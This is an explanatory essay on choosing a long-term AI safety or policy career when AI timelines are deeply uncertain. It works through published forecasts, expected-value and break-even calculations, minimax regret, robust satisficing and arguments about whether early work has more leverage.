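# How to choose a long-term career path under deep uncertainty about the future of AI

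## What does a person choosing a career not know about the future of AI?

A student in the last year of a computer science degree has two offers for 2027: a doctorate in machine learning, which she would finish around 2032, and a junior job on AI policy in a government department. She could see herself doing either, and she wants her work to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. The doctorate may make her much more useful if advanced AI is twenty years away, but if it is three years away, she would still be writing her thesis when it arrives.

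Most people who face the choice in this form belong to the AI safety or effective altruism communities, which overlap. People in AI safety try to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, through technical research and policy. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good, and many have chosen to focus on AI. Benjamin Todd co-founded the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, effective altruism's best-known source of career advice, which is named after the number of hours in a typical career.

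The student does not know when AI will change the world dramatically, though plenty of forecasters work on that question. She also does not know what the world will look like at that point, and so which work will be useful in it. Hardly anyone can help her with this. She does not know how good she would be at research or policy either, and she will learn that mainly by trying the work.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

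The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. An actuary who prices life insurance for ten thousand 40-year-olds faces risk, because death records show how often people die at that age. A person choosing a career faces uncertainty about AI, because there are no such records for civilisations that built advanced AI.

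Researchers who plan for climate change and water supply later developed methods for cases of the second kind, which they called decision making under deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, gives a standard definition. Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to outcomes, the probabilities to feed into it, or the value of the results. For a career choice, uncertainty about the model and the probabilities matters most.

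The student can still write down her own probabilities, but she should expect well-informed people to reject them and check whether she would make the same choice using theirs.

### When transformative AI comes

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated milestone. People often leave out the milestone, which causes a lot of needless argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen things that "timeline" can refer to, including the first system with a particular ability, the first effect in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These milestones could be years apart.

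In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord defines transformative AI as AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. Examples include AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress, or AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, and events will probably disrupt those that mature later. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, leaving a 10% chance that it comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later.

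Ord compares this with the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is known for expecting AI very soon. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, his median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The distribution has such a long right-hand tail that he gave only a 27% chance of AI reaching this milestone by 2028.

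Ord divides the same curve by US presidential term, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Someone who planned only for the likeliest term would be wrong about two times in three. The next term ends in January 2033, shortly after the student would finish her doctorate, so Kokotajlo's numbers give a roughly 63% chance that his milestone arrives before she finishes. Ord gives his own milestone only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. Part of the gap comes from the difference in milestones, and the rest from real disagreement.

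Ord advises holding broad timelines rather than short or long ones, for two reasons. First, very capable and informed people disagree, so a narrow distribution implies that one's equals have almost no chance of seeing the matter more clearly. Second, when those people write out their views in full, their distributions are wide. He cites surveys of thousands of AI researchers, in which the combined forecasts for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans had 80% intervals stretching from years to centuries.

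He also warns against two mistaken responses to this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever date suits you because the experts can't rule it out, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until the events have begun.

Ord's first argument depends on treating the people who disagree as equally credible. A good enough track record or strong new evidence could justify favoring one side, and some of each emerged in the second half of 2026.

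### What changed by December 2026

The new evidence concerned automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and development that produces better AI systems. This matters because the better systems would then speed up work on their successors. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how far this had gone at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and about 15 interviews with employees. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

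The figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the judgement.

Even so, it led Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, to revise its forecasts five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually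 all tasks before 2028. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had given a 27% chance that a similar milestone would arrive by his peak year of 2028.

The group had already shortened its timelines before making that forecast. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines were only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. Even their most aggressive August distribution gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred from METR's report in November. They are careful and correct their published models openly, but a forecast that can move this far in three months is still a poor basis for a five-year commitment, whichever way it moved.

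Others have shifted their forecasts in the same direction, but they still disagree. Mowshowitz thinks there is somewhat less than an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives it even odds by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Legg's bar is much lower than Ord's, so his date conflicts less with a median of 2038 than it seems to. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has narrowed his forecast to two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026).

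At the end of that month, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who has long expected slower progress, and the two still disagreed. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Their forecasts differ because they have different models of AI progress. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI does the research, progress will more likely than not speed up a great deal. Erdil doubts that AI systems working with a fixed stock of computer chips could keep improving their successors for long. No existing data settle which model is right, and this is the kind of dispute that the definition of deep uncertainty describes.

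By the end of 2028, the student would be in the second year of her doctorate. One informed person would tell her that the chance of an upheaval by then is 20%, and another would say it is over 50%. Early dates have become much more probable over the year, but late ones are still possible.

### How good the forecasts have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other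 important open problems. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. Company leaders were a little too optimistic.

An earlier check, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, compared median predictions for several benchmarks with the results and found most of them close. On FrontierMath, for instance, the median prediction was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The one clear miss was on the Cybench test, where forecasters underestimated the result by 20 percentage points. So forecasters don't always make errors as large as those Todd found, but when they miss, they tend to underestimate progress.

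This record shows that people have underrated what AI systems can do on tests, which doesn't justify moving every predicted date earlier. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Ord's milestone is also a change in the world, and forecasters have not so far predicted such changes too late.

The student also has reason to doubt how precisely she can forecast AI. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini looked at the 90% confidence intervals people had given him for AI progress. Many were so narrow that, on his example question, at most half of the respondents could be right whatever happened. If her own 90% interval feels embarrassingly wide, it is probably about the right width.

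### What the world will look like then

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the world to be much like today's, with the same leading companies and main technologies, and probably the same US president. By 2035, most of that could have changed. An investment bubble may have burst and removed today's leading firms. China may lead in chips, or have invaded Taiwan, where most of the West's chips come from. Unemployment may have reached double figures and changed what voters want from AI regulation. People may have stopped listening to those who now warn about AI, after so many years without the upheaval they talked about.

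This unknown affects the value of both offers. Contacts in one government department are most useful while that department matters, and a thesis on the weaknesses of present systems is most useful while people still build such systems. Ord concludes that the longer the timeline, the less a person should favour plans tailored to present conditions.

Todd combines the dates and the surrounding conditions into three scenarios. He described them in interviews when his book came out in May 2026, including one for The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026) and another for 80,000 Hours.

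In the first scenario, the leading companies automate AI research within one to four years. Each could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers on its existing chips, and might make five years of progress in a year or less. Very capable AI would appear before AI had taken over most jobs and before useful robots existed.

In the second, the companies are too optimistic. Growth in computing power slows towards 2030 as chip factories run out of spare capacity, and automated AI research slips to the early 2030s. Better software alone may not produce a sudden jump, but building many more chips would still accelerate progress over three to ten years.

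The third scenario is a plateau. Present methods stop yielding gains, or computing power becomes too expensive for revenue to cover, and further progress depends on a new approach, which could take several decades to arrive. Todd called this increasingly unlikely in May, and the evidence since then makes it look even less likely. He still includes it because limits on computing power could stall progress.

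### What the person will prove good at

The third unknown, which would exist without AI, is where a person will do well. Todd's book describes Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and was most drawn to the philosophy of mind. As he tells it to 80,000 Hours, she could not see how to do much good that way, tried several other paths, went into evidence-based policy and moved from there to AI policy. She came to lead the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. One success picked out by an adviser shows that such a route exists, but not how many people take it without success. It does suggest that a person's first interests are a weak guide to where she will do well.

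For comparing particular jobs Todd offers a framework of five parts, which he describes to The Cognitive Revolution:

- impact, the good that the job itself does;
- career capital, the skills, connections, credentials and character that she would build up in the job;
- personal fit, or how well she would do in the role compared with others who might take it;
- her other goals, including whatever else makes a job satisfying;
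- exploration value, what the job would teach her about which work suits her.

Reputation and savings belong under career capital too, since they also raise what a person can do later.

The student would probably do more good over the next two years in the policy job, and within a year she would learn a lot about whether she likes government. The doctorate would give her deeper skills and a credential, but its benefits would take longer to arrive. She can only guess how well either would suit her.

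How much each part should count depends on her time horizon, the span of years over which she expects her work could matter. Todd distinguishes this from an AI timeline. Her horizon runs to the years when she could do the most good, which for someone focused on AI are probably those just before and just after the decisive systems appear. If the change is gradual, there could be important work for 10 or 15 years afterwards. He thinks nearly everyone should plan over at least five to ten years. Career capital and exploration count for more when the horizon is long, because she has time to use what they bring, and immediate impact matters most when it is short. Two people could agree on how both offers score on all five counts and still be right to choose differently, if one expects to have four years and the other fifteen.

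## How can a range of possible dates be turned into a choice between two paths?

The standard method is to work out the expected value of each path. This is the average of what the path would achieve across the possible futures, with likelier futures counting for more. It takes four steps:

1. List the scenarios that matter to the choice, such as transformative AI arriving early or late.
2. Give each scenario a probability, so that they add up to 100%.
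3. Estimate what each path would achieve in each scenario. Any unit will do if it stays the same throughout. A year of work by a junior policy adviser could count as 1, for instance.
4. For each path, multiply every estimate by the probability of its scenario and add up the results.

A first-year university student worked through a small example in a 2026 blog post. The student could sprint, by learning machine learning full-time and trying to contribute to AI safety research as soon as possible, or invest, by staying at university, building deeper foundations and perhaps helping to bring others into the field.

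The freshman considered a short and a medium timeline and thought them equally likely. If the timeline is short, a sprinter starts behind more skilled people but still contributes something, while an investor has achieved nothing by the time everything changes. If it is medium, the sprinter has used up savings and energy without building deep skills, while the investor benefits greatly from having prepared.

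| | Short timeline (50%) | Medium timeline (50%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 |
| Invest | 0 | 50 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25 |

Investing comes out well ahead, but the freshman made these numbers up and told readers to use their own. It is often more useful to calculate how confident someone would have to be in a short timeline for sprinting to be the better choice.

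If that probability is *p*, sprinting is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and investing is worth 50(1 − *p*). The two are equal when 53*p* = 48, so *p* is about 0.91. On these figures, the freshman should sprint only if they are more than 91% sure that the timeline is short.

Suppose that investing would yield 10 in the medium scenario instead of 50. The two paths are then equal when 2 + 3*p* = 10(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 8/13, or about 62%. Many people are that confident in a short timeline, but hardly anyone should be 91% confident, which is the break-even point when investing yields 50.

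Any choice between two paths in two scenarios can be made quickly by comparing how far ahead each path is in the scenario that favors it. In the original example, sprinting is 5 units ahead if the timeline is short, and investing is 48 ahead if it is medium. Sprinting is therefore better only if a short timeline is more than 9.6 times (48/5) as likely as a medium one. With the lower payoff, the threshold falls to 1.6 (8/5).

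### Why the median date misleads

Many people instead plan around one date, usually the median, which is as likely to be too early as too late. Every long project then looks either worthless or unaffected. The final-year student would count a doctorate that ends in 2032 as useless if she planned around Kokotajlo's early-2026 median of 2030, but at full value if she planned around Ord's median of 2038.

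Using the whole distributions gives less extreme answers. On Kokotajlo's figures, she would still have had about a 37% chance of finishing before his milestone. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord does this calculation for a book of his own. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real effect and puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at 1 in 5, so the project keeps about 80% of its expected value. In Robert Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord adds that a five-year project could lose half its value this way and still be the best choice, if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative.

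A median date can also mislead when neither path is all or nothing. In *Timelines to what?*, a post for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Trevor Levin (2026) considers someone choosing between an entry-level policy job and a master's degree in public policy. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028, then make the person 40% more effective in each year through 2036. After that, the rest of their résumé would matter more.

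Suppose the median date for transformative AI is the end of 2033. Someone who takes the job works for seven years before then. Someone who takes the degree works for five years at 1.4 times the effect, and 5 × 1.4 is also 7, so the two paths are tied.

If the median stays the same but AI is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2028, 2033 or 2036, the job gives 2, 7 or 10 years of work, an average of 6.3. The degree gives 0, 7 or 11.2, an average of 6.1, so the job is better. If the earliest date is 2032 instead of 2028, the averages become 7.7 for the job and 7.9 for the degree. The median is 2033 in both cases, but the better choice changes because it depends on the average number of working years, and the median is a poor guide to that average.

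Levin makes the same correction with a full distribution divided into four-year blocks, and the degree comes out barely ahead.

### Counting important decisions instead of dates

Levin then argues that the table shouldn't use the arrival of AI, because that treats a milestone as a deadline. People will make some of the most important decisions about AI before it arrives and others afterward. If humanity survives the most dangerous systems, it will still have to decide how to use the abilities AI provides. So he asks how the importance of these decisions is spread over time.

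His figures come from a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt forecasts roughly a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by March 2031. He nevertheless assigned only 15% of the importance for decisions to the years before 2029, with 25% for 2029–32, 20% for 2033–36 and 40% for later years.

A path's score for each period is its effectiveness in that period multiplied by the period's importance. The degree path's score is zero until 2029 because the person is still studying. After 2036 the two paths have equal scores because the degree no longer makes a difference.

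| Period | Decision importance | Job | Degree | Leverage weight | Job, weighted | Degree, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 45 | 0 |
| 2029–32 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 1 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–36 | 20 | 20 | 28 | 1 | 20 | 28 |
| After 2036 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 103 | | 103.3 | 76.3 |

Without the weights, the degree scores 103 and the job 100. The last three columns weight each scenario by leverage, or how much difference a given amount of work makes if that scenario happens. Levin gives early scenarios three times the weight of the middle ones, mainly because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is clearer what they should aim at. He gives late scenarios a third of the middle weight. With these weights, the job scores 103 and the degree 76.

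He calls the combined measure "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage", or DIAL. It is each period's importance multiplied by its leverage weight, with the results rescaled to add up to 100%. In this case, the shares are 44% before 2029, 24% in 2029–32, 19% in 2033–36 and 13% later. The degree would use up the years before 2029, which had 15% of the importance before the adjustment for leverage.

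The choice therefore depends on the weights, which are the least reliable numbers in the table. Levin adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and he says they may be totally wrong. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early scenarios deserve extra weight. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, observes that people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones would let them have more impact.

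Taking the degree gives up 15 points of work before 2029, multiplied by the weight given to those years. It gains 40% of the 45 points between 2029 and 2036, which is 18. The loss and the gain are equal when the weight is 18/15, or 1.2, so the person choosing only has to decide whether work before 2029 counts for at least 1.2 times as much as work in the eight years after it. The weight on the years after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because both paths score the same there.

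### What the method can do when every input is a guess

Finding that 1.2 is an example of a sensitivity test, in which someone changes one input at a time to see whether the choice changes. The same can be done with the other inputs in the table:

- **The benefit of the degree.** With no extra weight on the early years, the degree has to raise effectiveness by a third to break even. With a weight of 3, it has to double it.
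- **Work done while studying.** If the person could do a fifth as much useful work during the degree as in the job, the weight at which the choice flips would rise from 1.2 to 1.5.
- **Decision importance.** If 5 points move from the years after 2036 to the years before 2029, the degree loses by 98 to 100 even without leverage weights.

The last test matters because some prominent forecasts have moved earlier since Levin published Greenblatt's shares in June 2026. The degree leads by only three points, so even a fairly small change could erase its lead.

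Another test is to change the table's assumption that work done in 2027 affects only decisions made before 2029. If a rule that a junior official helped write in 2027 still shaped decisions in 2031, the job would deserve more credit than it gets in the table.

In the freshman's example, some inputs barely change the required confidence. Doubling what sprinting achieves on a medium timeline, from 2 to 4, lowers it only from 91% to 90%, but cutting the value of investing to 10 lowers it to 62%. So the freshman would learn more by asking people who took the slow route what it let them do than by reading another AI forecast.

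The freshman can also try probabilities from people who disagree. Here, a short timeline means that AI surpasses the top human experts before 2029. Erdil gives this a probability of around 20% and Kokotajlo over 50%, while the AI Futures Project's range for an even earlier date goes up to 65%. If investing yields 50, it beats sprinting at all of these probabilities. If investing yields 10, it still wins at 20% and 50%, but at 65% sprinting wins by 3.95 to 3.5.

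Researchers who study deep uncertainty run such tests on a much larger scale. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe a study in which Robalino and Lempert compared taxes and subsidies for cutting carbon emissions across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. Robalino and Lempert then mapped which policy did better under which probabilities, much as the freshman can find the confidence level at which sprinting becomes better than investing.

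Some people object that this makes guesswork look precise. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso make a strong version of this objection in *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2010), where they discuss a 17-year-old who scores colleges on a spreadsheet. Her scores are guesses, and so are her weights, because she may not care about the same things in two years. Adding probabilities to allow for these errors only adds more guesses. They conclude that maximizing expected value can be self-deceptive when nobody can specify the probabilities.

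The usual reply is that a person who refuses to write down numbers still has to choose, and the choice will imply something about the numbers. Michelle Ma makes this argument in *The practical value of flawed models*, responding to a critic who did not want people to base life decisions on a forecast as rough as *AI 2027*. She argues that staying in one's present job is also a bet, usually based on a cruder model that nobody has written down. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, similarly says that climate policy should keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

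This reply is right that a choice can't avoid the uncertainty, but it doesn't justify trusting a lead of 103 to 100. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) offers a useful principle, the law of decreasing credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. A probability of "somewhere between 20% and 65%" is easier to defend than one of 43%. If the range is enough to choose between the paths, there is no reason to give a more precise figure. Similarly, *what would your preferred state of the timelines discourse be?* advises against committing to 40 or 50 without a reason for preferring one to the other.

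If the path that comes out ahead changes within the defensible range, the calculation hasn't settled the choice, but it has shown which question to look into next. People who already want to do a doctorate will also tend to give it generous payoffs, and no range removes that bias. One way to check for it is to ask somebody who favours the other path to fill in the table.

### Rules that do without probabilities

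Some decision theorists prefer rules that don't use probabilities. The simplest, maximin, is to choose the path with the best worst case. The freshman's worst result is 2 from sprinting and 0 from investing, so under maximin the freshman would choose sprinting. That would be true however large the best possible payoff from investing was, which seems far too cautious.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage analysed in 1951, is a more reasonable rule. A path's regret in a scenario is the difference between what it achieves and what the best available path would have achieved. The rule is to choose the path whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

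| | Regret if short | Regret if medium | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 48 |
| Invest | 5 − 0 = 5 | 0 | 5 |

Investing wins here too. It would still win if it yielded only 10, because its largest regret would be 5, compared with 8 for sprinting. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains that planners of public infrastructure like this rule because it concentrates on scenarios in which the choice makes a real difference, and because nobody has to defend a probability.

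But with two paths and two scenarios, minimax regret in effect treats the scenarios as equally likely. It always selects the same path as an expected-value calculation at even odds, because both compare the size of the two gaps. For someone who was 70% sure of a short timeline, and expected investing to yield 10 on a long one, sprinting would have an expected value of 4.1 and investing 3. Minimax regret would still select investing, because it ignores their beliefs about the dates.

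Anderson and Zachary identify two further problems. First, an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose investing yields 10 on a medium timeline, and the freshman hears of a long shot that would yield 9 on a short timeline and nothing on a medium one. The regret from investing on a short timeline rises from 5 to 9. The largest regrets are now 8 for sprinting, 9 for investing and 10 for the long shot, so the rule switches from investing to sprinting. At even odds, the expected values of sprinting and investing are still 3.5 and 5.

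Second, the result depends heavily on which scenarios are listed. If the freshman added a very unlikely one in which sprinting achieved 20 and investing achieved nothing, that scenario alone would determine the choice. Anderson and Zachary write that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with "a similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of specific scenarios".

Regret in this technical sense also differs from the feeling of regret. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord says that choosing a plan to minimize regret is a common mistake in thinking about timelines. He means people who avoid long projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made years of their work obsolete. That feeling pushes people towards sprinting. In the freshman's example, the formal rule favors investing, because it gives full weight to the opportunity that a sprinter would miss.

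Schwartz and colleagues prefer robust satisficing, in which a person decides what result would be good enough and then picks the path that achieves it across the widest range of possible futures. The college applicant would ask how wrong her estimates could be before each college became unsatisfactory. The college with the highest score on the spreadsheet may not be the one that remains satisfactory under the largest errors.

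The freshman's answer depends on how many units count as good enough. If 2 are enough, sprinting succeeds in both scenarios and investing in only one. If 3 are needed, sprinting succeeds only on a short timeline and investing only on a medium one. To break that tie, the freshman has to decide which kind of future covers the wider range, which looks a lot like deciding which is more probable. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this worry about robust satisficing in general, though they think its defenders may be able to answer it.

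Ma raises a more practical doubt, arguing that in AI policy the best plan for a short timeline can differ so much from the best plan for a long one that a compromise does poorly in both cases. Someone who expects AI within a few years might go straight into state-level policy, while someone who expects to have 30 years might build expertise in a federal institution. In such cases, even rough evidence about each plan's likely results can be more useful than searching for a plan that is acceptable on every timeline.

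Expected value is the better guide to impact for someone who wants to do as much good as possible, because a large enough success in one scenario can make up for a failure in another. The final-year student's own rent and health don't balance out across scenarios in this way, so she could set a minimum for each, rule out any path that would probably leave her below either minimum, and compare the remaining paths by expected value.

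## Does a person's work count for more if advanced AI comes soon?

Levin's choice between the job and the degree depended on how much extra weight to give work done before 2029. People in AI safety have argued for more than a decade about whether early work deserves extra weight.

How much good a person's work would do if advanced AI came soon is separate from how likely that is. A person can think an early arrival unlikely and still choose work suited to that scenario, if it would do enough extra good in that case.

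### The case for aiming early

Greenblatt, who supplied Levin's figures for the importance of decisions, argues in a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines* that most people should focus on short timelines. He uses "most people" to mean most of the field's labour, weighted by quality, so the advice applies mainly to those who are already good at the work.

A person's work counts for more if advanced AI comes soon partly because fewer others will have contributed. If AI research becomes fully automated in three years, hardly anyone will have worked on the dangers except the people who take them seriously now. If it takes fifteen, governments, companies and many newcomers will have had time to join in, so one more person will make less difference.

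It is also easier to tell what work would be useful if advanced AI comes soon. Levin argues in the newsletter Multiplier that we probably know which companies and countries would build the decisive systems, roughly which techniques they would use, and which politicians would be in charge. A researcher preparing for 2028 can test safeguards on the immediate predecessors of the systems she is worried about, whereas for 2040 she would have to guess what the systems will be like. Greenblatt adds that people tend to think more practically about events that are close.

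He also thinks that AI is more dangerous if it arrives soon, which leaves more risk for people to remove. Greater danger strengthens his case only up to a point. Delaney refers to a "logistic success curve", on which a given amount of work multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. If *s* is the chance of success, a little extra work raises it in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*). This is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely, but 0.09 when the chance of success is either 10% or 90%. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% for an early arrival and 10% for a late one should therefore count early work for nearly three times as much. Someone whose figures are 90% and 50% should do the reverse and concentrate on the futures with a realistic chance of success.

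Finally, Greenblatt argues that work aimed at an early date usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late date is less useful if AI comes early. Delaney notes that a person who prepared for an early date will have time to make a new plan if the date passes. Building a community is an exception, because it takes years of successive effort and can't be rushed at the end. One critic also told Greenblatt that urgency can do harm, because Anthropic and others have used the prospect of an early arrival to justify advancing the technology themselves.

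His conclusion doesn't require early work to count for much more than late work, because he thinks advanced AI is quite likely to arrive soon. He gives fully automated AI research roughly even odds of arriving by early 2031, and in his reply to Ord he gave it a 25% chance within two and a half years. At even odds, early work only has to count for slightly more than late work. For someone who gives the next five years a 1 in 5 chance, as Ord does for transformative AI, early work has to count for four times as much.

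### Where the argument came from

Ord had written about the question in 2014, when he came close to the opposite advice. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a paper for the Global Priorities Project, he asked which kinds of work against existential risks do the most good early and which do the most good late. (Existential risks are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.)

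The further away a threat is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take and what would help against it. Someone could spend ten years making one kind of AI safe, then learn that the danger lay elsewhere or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. So, other things being equal, research on a specific risk is worth more when the risk is close.

Other kinds of work gain from an early start. It is easier to change a movement's direction before it has gone far, and a person who learns a skill early has more years to use it. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to go through many stages in order, so adding people near the deadline doesn't help much.

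Ord found it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction had ten times as much. He relied on surveys that put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, then 25 to 35 years away. His median for transformative AI is now 2038, which is close to the earlier dates but less than half as far away as they were in 2014. By his own reasoning, that shifts the balance towards direct work.

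A year later, Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) expressed the question as a formula. He compared work aimed at AI arriving soon, meaning within 20 years, with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that.

His main assumption was that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is. It might take a hundred years of one researcher's time, or a hundred thousand. When the uncertainty spans so many orders of magnitude, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. The value of an extra year of work is then roughly proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total researcher-years people will have worked by the time they need a solution. If ten times as many researcher-years go into the problem, each is worth a tenth as much.

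To compare the value of work on the two cases, he multiplied three ratios: how likely the soon case is relative to the later one, how well people can aim work at each now, and how much more work the later case will eventually receive. His colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

By their estimates, work aimed at advanced AI coming soon was about three times as valuable as work aimed at it coming later, although they thought the soon case less than a quarter as likely. Leaving out probability, work for the soon case had 15 times the leverage.

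He then tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. Suppose a new project raises the total work done so far by 1%, and the field keeps growing in proportion. The total will still be 1% larger whenever AI arrives, and an extra 1% always adds the same amount to the chance of success, so neglect gives an early arrival no advantage. The comparison then depends only on the ratio of probabilities, 0.22, and the amount of past work on each case. The median estimate was that the later case had already received three times as much work as the early one. Work for the early case was therefore worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as work for the later case, which makes work for the later case worth about 1.5 times as much.

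Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and warned that the result depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. His colleagues' estimates also varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every ratio and 153 with the highest.

A person choosing a job can still use the models to ask whether the work would mainly solve problems or mainly bring in other people to solve them. A researcher who tests safeguards is closer to the first model and has good reason to give more weight to scenarios in which advanced AI comes early. Someone who teaches or recruits is closer to the second, provided AI comes late enough for the recruits to contribute.

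### What the future would be worth

In their Forethought note, the philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor make the fullest case against favouring early dates. They compare three dates for fully automated AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They accept that early scenarios are more neglected and more dangerous, but point out that a later date gives people time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. Some dangers, such as AI-assisted coups, have had detailed public analysis only in the last few years, so people could find much better ways to help given another decade.

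They also argue that preventing a catastrophe is worth only as much as the future it saves. They therefore separate two ways of doing good:

- **Preventing AI takeover**, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. The value of this work is the reduction in the chance of takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without one.
- **Improving the future if there is no takeover**, for instance by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. The value of this work is the improvement, multiplied by the chance that humanity avoids takeover.

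To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed the probability of clearing four hurdles in turn, then multiplied the results. These are Taylor's figures, with MacAskill's totals underneath:

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% | 96% | 95% |
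| Enough of the people with power have good values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect well and bargain well with others | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Taylor's total | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| MacAskill's total | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both think the future would be most valuable if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035. They estimate it would be 30–50% more valuable than if this happened in 2027, and 55–90% more valuable than if it happened in 2045. The 90% is too high because the note gives Taylor's 2045 total as 0.14, but her four figures multiply to 0.157. With that corrected, the range for the 2045 comparison is roughly 60–75%.

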